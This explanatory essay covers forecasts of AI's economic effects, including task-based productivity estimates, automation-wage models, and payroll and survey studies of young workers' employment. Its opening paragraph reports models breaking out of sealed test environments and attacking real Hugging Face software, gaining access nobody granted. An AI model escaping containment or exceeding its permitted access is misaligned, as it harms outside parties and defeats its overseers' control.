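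Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people confuse a system's capability, meaning what it can do, with its power, meaning what people let it do. They think people can keep even very capable AI under human oversight. An incident in July 2026 tests this idea. OpenAI was using a benchmark to test its models' ability to exploit software flaws in sealed-off environments. The models broke out and attacked real software at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hattiangadi and colleagues blame OpenAI, which had removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks without adequate supervision. That supports the view that people decide how much power AI has. But the models also gained access nobody meant to give them, so the more capable a system is, the harder it is to limit its power.

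In November 2026 the two authors and Rishi Bommasani announced a nonprofit research organisation to work on these problems. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions about AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles to using it. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while many people who want to protect existing institutions take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and his co-authors want to take both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but report that in their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote.

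Kapoor and colleagues' best example is medicine. Suppose discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. Even instantaneous discovery would leave eight years of testing, and halving the testing time would save another four. They therefore want research on how to make trials faster and more efficient, for example by replacing some with computer simulations, and on how regulators would have to change. AGI might also help with this, but regulators and hospitals can start without it.

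Kapoor and colleagues make a similar argument about safety. Most discussion is about making AI models themselves safe, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Companies have little reason to pay for most of it, because the benefits go to everyone. Resilience is also a good investment under almost any forecast of AGI. For example, a hospital with secure software and good backups can recover from an attack whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign government or an AI system.

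## How does the AGI goal shape predictions about jobs?

Economists and AI executives make very different predictions about jobs, partly because they mean different things by "AI". In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years. A year later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that it could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Acemoglu was thinking of a tool that makes certain tasks cheaper, while Amodei's company is trying to build a system that can do the whole job. Anyone who takes AGI as the goal starts by imagining a new kind of worker, and can easily go from there to predicting mass unemployment.

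### Adding up tasks

Acemoglu published his estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It uses a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten, which says that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by about

share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu put the share of tasks at 4.6% and the average saving at 14.4%, which gives 0.66% over ten years. He then lowered this to 0.53%, because AI will do the easiest tasks first and save less on the rest.

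Acemoglu combined two estimates to get the 4.6% figure. Researchers had rated which tasks language models could help with, and these made up 19.9% of the economy. Another study suggested that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of such tasks, and 23% of 19.9% is 4.6%. For the saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments with early AI assistants. One made customer service staff 14% more productive, and the other cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40%. The average is 27%, but labour is only 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%.

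The 23% figure is the most outdated. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a bakery that wants a camera to inspect its ingredients may have to pay for a custom system. A general-purpose model needs much less setup, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that nearly half of American workers have adopted AI. The 27% also looks low, since the experiments tested assistants that helped a person with a task, whereas the best agent now completes 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The 19.9% predates agents that can operate a computer, so it is probably too low as well, though it's harder to say by how much.

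Here is the calculation with 50% in place of 23%, and with the better of the two experiments in place of their average:

| Input | Acemoglu, 2024 | Updated, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Part of those tasks where using AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 53.5% |
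| Gain in productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 2.1% |

The 50% figure is high for 2026, because it counts workers as having adopted AI even if they only ask a chatbot to write one email a week. But Acemoglu was estimating what would be profitable by about 2034, and 50% may well be too low by then.

The updated gain is three times the original but still only about 0.2% a year. Even if AI did all the exposed tasks with no human labour, the gain would be 19.9% × 53.5%, or about 11% over ten years.

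The implied effect on jobs is also small. With the updated inputs, AI saves 40% of the labour on about 10% of tasks, or 4% of all work. The United States has about 160 million workers, so a 4% saving equals the work of 6.4 million people over ten years. That is 53,000 a month, compared with the roughly five million Americans who leave or lose a job in an ordinary month.

Acemoglu's calculation takes the list of tasks as given, so it leaves out new products and faster research. He thought AI's scientific breakthroughs were unlikely to matter much within ten years, which is harder to defend now that METR has found that AI is speeding up AI research. But his estimate is low mainly because he assumes AI can help with only a fifth of the economy's tasks. Someone who expects AGI expects that share to approach 100%, and needs a different model because Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small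 changes.

### When machines can do every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing each task needs. In their model, people can do all the tasks, while machines can do every task below a level of complexity that keeps rising.

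The tasks complement one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, where twice as many cooks are little use without more waiters. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (the machines) and *L* the amount of labour. For one version of the model, in which tasks are fairly poor substitutes for each other, output is

1 / (*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*)

as long as people do only the tasks that machines can't. The wage is what one more unit of labour would add to output. With *L* = 1, and a wage of 1 before any automation, the results are:

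| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 units of capital | Wage with 16 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.56 | 3.54 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first, automation is good for workers. Machines do half the tasks cheaply and in large quantities, so the other half, which only people can do, becomes scarce and valuable. But with 4 units of capital, once 80% of tasks are automated, so few are left for people that some workers have to compete with machines, and then every worker earns what a machine would earn for the same work. With 16 units of capital, this happens only at 94%.

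Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Suppose automation rises from 50% to 80%. If this takes thirty years and capital grows from 4 units to 16, wages rise from 2.56 to 6.25. If the same increase in automation takes three years and capital has no time to grow, wages fall from 2.56 to 1.

Once machines can do everything, extra capital no longer raises wages. With 16 units of capital, output at full automation is 17, the highest in the example, but the wage is 1, so workers receive 6% of output. In the real economy, how low wages would fall depends on the cost of the machines, because nobody will pay a person much more than the price of a machine that does the same work.

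Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. In "business as usual", some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and wages rise forever at about the pace of the past century. In two AGI scenarios, machines can do everything after 20 years or after five, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Growth is up to ten times as fast as in business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the last scenario, AI rapidly automates office work but many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

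In the model, everyone keeps working however low the wage, but in reality minimum wages and rent would turn part of the fall in wages into unemployment. The model also has a single typical household that owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wage collapses. Most real households own little capital and would do badly unless governments taxed and redistributed the gains. Korinek and Suh also find that society could hold wages up by reserving enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people, and that slowing automation could help workers a lot but would reduce output.

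The model can't be used to predict whether any of this will happen, because the speed of automation and the complexity of the hardest human task are both assumptions. But it shows that the forecasts differ because the researchers asked different questions, not just because some were more optimistic. Acemoglu asked how much cheaper a fifth of the economy's tasks will get, while Korinek and Suh asked what happens when hardly any tasks are left for people.

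### What people predicted

Public predictions are easier to compare once we know how much of the work their authors expect machines to take over:

| Prediction | Picture of AI | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within about five years | Replaces one profession | There are more radiologists than before |
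| Dario Amodei, May 2025: AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years | Does most junior office work | Has not happened, but the deadline is in 2030 |
| Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, 2026: this year's graduates could face the highest unemployment in years | Same, but sooner | No significant rise over the summer |
| Jensen Huang, 2026: talk of AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense" | A tool that increases demand for workers | True of total employment so far, doubtful for some young workers |

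Amodei's prediction is the best known, and the 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* cited it to explain why such a study was needed. The prediction resembles Korinek and Suh's last scenario, in which office work is automated first and harder tasks remain. Amodei also said that unemployment could rise to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". The America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* quotes this passage and argues that no such catastrophe has occurred. The one-year mark, May 2026, passed with unemployment well below 10%.

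The office-jobs prediction has more than three years left to run, so we can only check whether it is on course. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by about 11% in the 43 months to June 2026, or 0.27% a month. To halve by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 1.2% a month after June 2026, four and a half times as fast. This comparison is generous to Amodei because it counts losses from November 2022, two and a half years before he spoke. Age is also only a rough guide to who has an entry-level job. The decline could accelerate suddenly if AI agents become dependable, but if the trend so far continues, employment will fall by much less than half.

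Sam Altman has admitted he expected more job displacement by now than has occurred, as Fairlie and Wu (2026) report in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They also collected the remarks by Fink and Huang.

Some companies say the job losses have begun. Jack Dorsey laid off about 4,000 people in February 2026, nearly half of his company's staff. American employers announced nearly 444,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026 and attributed 23% of them, or about 102,000, to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (cited in Encoura, 2026). AI was the leading reason given, although total cuts were lower than a year before. At the usual rate, American employers lay off about ten million people in six months.

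An employer's stated reason for layoffs is also weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Shareholders would rather hear that a company is getting ahead with AI than that it hired too many people or that sales are poor. The investor Marc Andreessen called AI a scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies and has reason to play down the harm. But Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI's effects will be slow, reached a similar conclusion after looking at cases in software, where he found that each company that blamed AI for layoffs was under financial pressure.

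### The argument that diffusion is slow

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out their general view of AI and work in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each has its own speed limit, so better models can arrive every few months while the economy takes decades to change.

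In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone companies reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He distinguished four things that people tend to lump together: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks as people do, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None implies any of the others, so a company could automate its own research next year while clinical trials still took as long as they do now.

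His main example was software engineering, where agents have spread fastest. Engineers decide what to build, write the code and deliver it, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. Even before agents, writing code was only about a third of the work. If agents make that third ten times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job takes 70% of the time it used to. A company that wants the same software then needs 30% fewer engineers, rather than the 90% fewer it would need if the whole job were ten times faster.

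Demand for software may not stay the same, though. Suppose AI doubles productivity in an occupation and prices fall by half as a result. If customers then buy 1.4 times as much, the occupation needs 30% fewer workers. If they buy 2.8 times as much, it needs 40% more. Narayanan thinks many kinds of office work are like the second case. Software employment has grown about 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, even though each new generation of tools made programmers far more productive. AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable.

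He also mentioned cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers. But the story ended worse than he described, because the number of American bank tellers has fallen by more than a third since about 2010, as customers began to bank by phone. Farmers can't rely on rising demand either, because people eat only so much however cheap food gets. Past growth in employment shows that automation doesn't have to destroy an occupation, but we can't use it to predict which occupations will be like translation and which like farming.

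Another obstacle is unreliability. Narayanan pointed out that an agent with 70% accuracy might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, or might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. A company can hand over 70% of the work in the first case, but hardly any in the second. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability, which includes whether agents notice their own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. In OpenAI's internal data, agents likewise got much better at long tasks but only slightly more dependable.

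Setting up AI also has a fixed cost, which small companies find harder to recover. In Lorica's *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026), Neil Thompson, who directs a research group on technology at MIT, cites this cost as a reason to expect gradual change. If a system costs $1 million to set up and saves $15,000 per worker over its life, a company with 67 workers breaks even and one with 20 loses $700,000.

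### What if AI can install itself?

These obstacles apply to a tool, but AGI would be more like a new colleague. Factory owners took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity, largely because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff. A company that hires an accountant doesn't have to redesign anything, because the accountant learns how the company works, uses the existing software and asks when something is unclear. An AI that could do the same would require little reorganization, and could carry out the rest itself. It would also undermine the reply that people will always be busy deciding and delivering, because a system that matches people at all mental work could do those parts too.

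Companies that resist AI wouldn't necessarily slow its spread. A new firm that used AI for nearly everything would have no old habits to change and could take customers from established firms by charging less. People have also adopted AI quickly. By mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out, 46% of American adults in one survey were using language models at work.

Narayanan answers parts of this. Using a chatbot at work is very different from reorganizing a company around it, so adoption figures can rise quickly without much change in the number of jobs. The law often bars AI from decisions about patients or defendants, and legislators change laws slowly. Much of what a profession knows is not written down. He regards a future in which AI owns and runs companies as dystopian and wants governments to prevent it. That is a reason to want slow diffusion, but it doesn't show that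 diffusion will be slow, and he says the outcome is not guaranteed. He also keeps the exception for self-improving AI that he and Kapoor made in 2025.

One of his arguments is already out of date. In July he thought that language models were nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great scientific discoveries, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Four months later Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The speed of diffusion doesn't depend much on whether AI can do mathematics. It depends more on whether AI can learn a job the way a new accountant does, and confident claims about what models can't do have often been wrong.

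His central claim, that nothing a company does in a laboratory will *suddenly* end *everyone's* work, is still very probably right as he worded it. Plumbers and nurses won't lose their jobs to a model release, and most employers will need at least a few years to adopt the technology. But a slower or less general change could still do great harm. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse both when full automation takes five years and when it takes 20. Workers in the model are protected by tasks that machines can't do and by capital having time to grow. Decades of slow diffusion would provide the time, but they wouldn't guarantee that such tasks remain.

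### The payroll study of young workers

The most widely discussed evidence on jobs so far is a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University, first published in August 2025 and most recently revised in August 2026. They use payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for more than 26 million Americans. They follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a time. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could speed up, and compare how employment changed in each group after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

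Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. They report a gap of 19% because young people's employment in the exposed occupations is now at 89% of its old level, which is 19% less than the 110% it would have reached had it also grown by 10%. About half of that gap comes from growth in other jobs, so headlines about a 19% fall are wrong.

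Earlier versions gave 13% and then 16%, but used a different method that adjusted for firm-wide changes. The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the current measure, so it widened by four points in eleven months. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

Some details fit the explanation that AI is responsible. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Employment fell for young workers in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, which language models are trained on, and rose for experienced workers in jobs that depend on practice. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies and computing occupations, so a slump in the technology industry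 doesn't fully explain it.

They nevertheless say they have not shown that AI is the cause. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, lists several problems. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. National surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices. The sample also contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country.

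The timing is the most awkward of these. A note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, describes work by Lee Tucker, who found that exposed industries began hiring fewer young people immediately after ChatGPT's release. Employers could hardly have learned to replace junior staff with a chatbot within a few weeks, and after adjustment some of the trends may have started even earlier. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, either of which could have slowed hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which is hard to explain without AI. Both explanations could be right if higher interest rates started the decline in hiring and AI prolonged it.

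### Studies that find little or nothing

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the whole labour market instead. Its researchers measure how quickly the mix of occupations changes by calculating the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to turn one year's mix into another's. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, occupations exposed to it would shrink and the mix would change unusually fast. In their own account of their first result, published by Brookings, the researchers wrote that the labour market was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported that they found no discernible disruption, and that weak demand and inflation did more than AI to explain why people struggled to find work.

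The lab's findings were similar a year later. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Shifts in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival either.

This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because the two measure very different groups. Suppose that people aged 22 to 25 are 8% of the workforce and two fifths of them work in exposed occupations. A 19% gap in their employment would equal 0.6% of all jobs. A measure of the entire labour market could easily miss that, even though it would be very bad for the young workers affected.

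Fairlie and Wu's study, published in September 2026, is a more serious challenge because it covers the same age group. They used a monthly government survey to track unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had finished studying. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They thought 2026 might be the first summer in which enough workplaces used AI for the effect to show.

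Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, two groups that a generally weak economy would also affect. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026.

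However, unemployment and employment in an occupation can move differently. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, but ADP's payrolls include one fewer young programmer. The growth in young people's employment in less exposed occupations fits this explanation. So does *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), which works out how exposed each degree subject is from the jobs its graduates took before language models spread. The Census Bureau's summary of the paper reports that initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by five percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors.

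A five-point fall in employment is harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu's result, but not impossible. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects, a five-point fall among them would lower employment among all graduates by only one point, which a survey with a limited number of recent graduates might not detect.

Other researchers disagree about pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment company Apollo, compared 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They found that real wage growth fell 6.7% in exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse, with fewer jobs for the young and little change in base pay. Edlich and Slok found the largest effect among service workers and the lowest paid, which raises doubts about whether AI is the cause. Low-paid workers had received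 unusually large rises just after the pandemic, and their wage growth was likely to slow anyway.

In *Class of 2026* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute also doubts that exposure to AI explains young graduates' weak job market. It notes that young graduates were more likely in 2017 than they are now to work in jobs that don't require a degree. But the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) says that other researchers in the United States and Britain have found similar declines in the hiring of young people for exposed jobs.

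These studies make it likely that employers are hiring fewer young people for certain kinds of office work, partly because of AI. They don't support the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. This is roughly what we would expect from the task-based picture, but it doesn't refute the AGI picture, which is about systems that companies don't have yet. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a long time before they collapse, so we can infer little from a healthy labour market today about a future in which machines can do nearly everything.

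### Predictions that change what they predict

People act on predictions about AI and jobs before economists have settled whether they are right. A company that expects much better AI agents next year may decide not to hire trainees this year. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, warns in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that employers may change their hiring plans before they use any AI, and that workers may change which skills they learn. Some junior jobs can therefore disappear because employers expect AI to replace them, even if it doesn't. The economist Claudia Sahm has asked where future senior staff would come from if junior roles disappeared. A company that stopped hiring trainees because of a mistaken forecast would discover the problem only years later, when it ran short of experienced people.

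Students seem to be reacting too. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports figures released on 29 October by the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from American universities. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science, until recently one of the fastest-growing subjects, fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, although undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly. The fall over two years was 18%, which implies a drop of about 7% in the first year. Graduate enrolment in the subject fell by 27% over the same two years.

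Goldman Sachs had noticed students moving between subjects before these figures appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank's researchers traced where graduates of more than 180 subjects worked and how easily AI could automate those occupations. In the past, students took a few years to respond to a worse job market, because they had to see older friends struggle first and because it is hard to change subject halfway through a degree. The researchers thought the present shift might be quicker because AI gets so much attention.

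The enrolment figures count students, not jobs, so they don't support the headline about AI taking jobs. They also can't show that students chose other subjects because they feared AI. Computing graduates were already having trouble finding work after technology companies cut back, and students could have reacted to that without having any opinion about AGI. The number of new computer science students also fell by about half between 2000 and 2005, after the dot-com crash, and later recovered to record levels. Many graduate students in computing come from abroad, so stricter American visa policies may explain much of the 27%.

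If students were avoiding AI in general, enrolment should also have fallen in other subjects exposed to AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no such pattern, and suggests that students may not know how AI should change their choice of subject or may expect courses to adapt. Trouble in the technology industry is therefore a more likely explanation for the fall in computing enrolment, though headlines about AI writing most of the code at leading companies probably discouraged some students too.

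The figures also don't show that the students who left were right. If Narayanan is correct that cheaper software creates demand for more of it, those who stayed may graduate into a shortage of engineers, but if Amodei is correct, they will graduate as the jobs they trained for disappear. Most students who started in 2026 will finish in 2030, the deadline for his prediction. By then there will be fewer young programmers because fewer people studied programming, so it will be hard to tell from payroll counts how many jobs were lost to AI and how many had no applicants.
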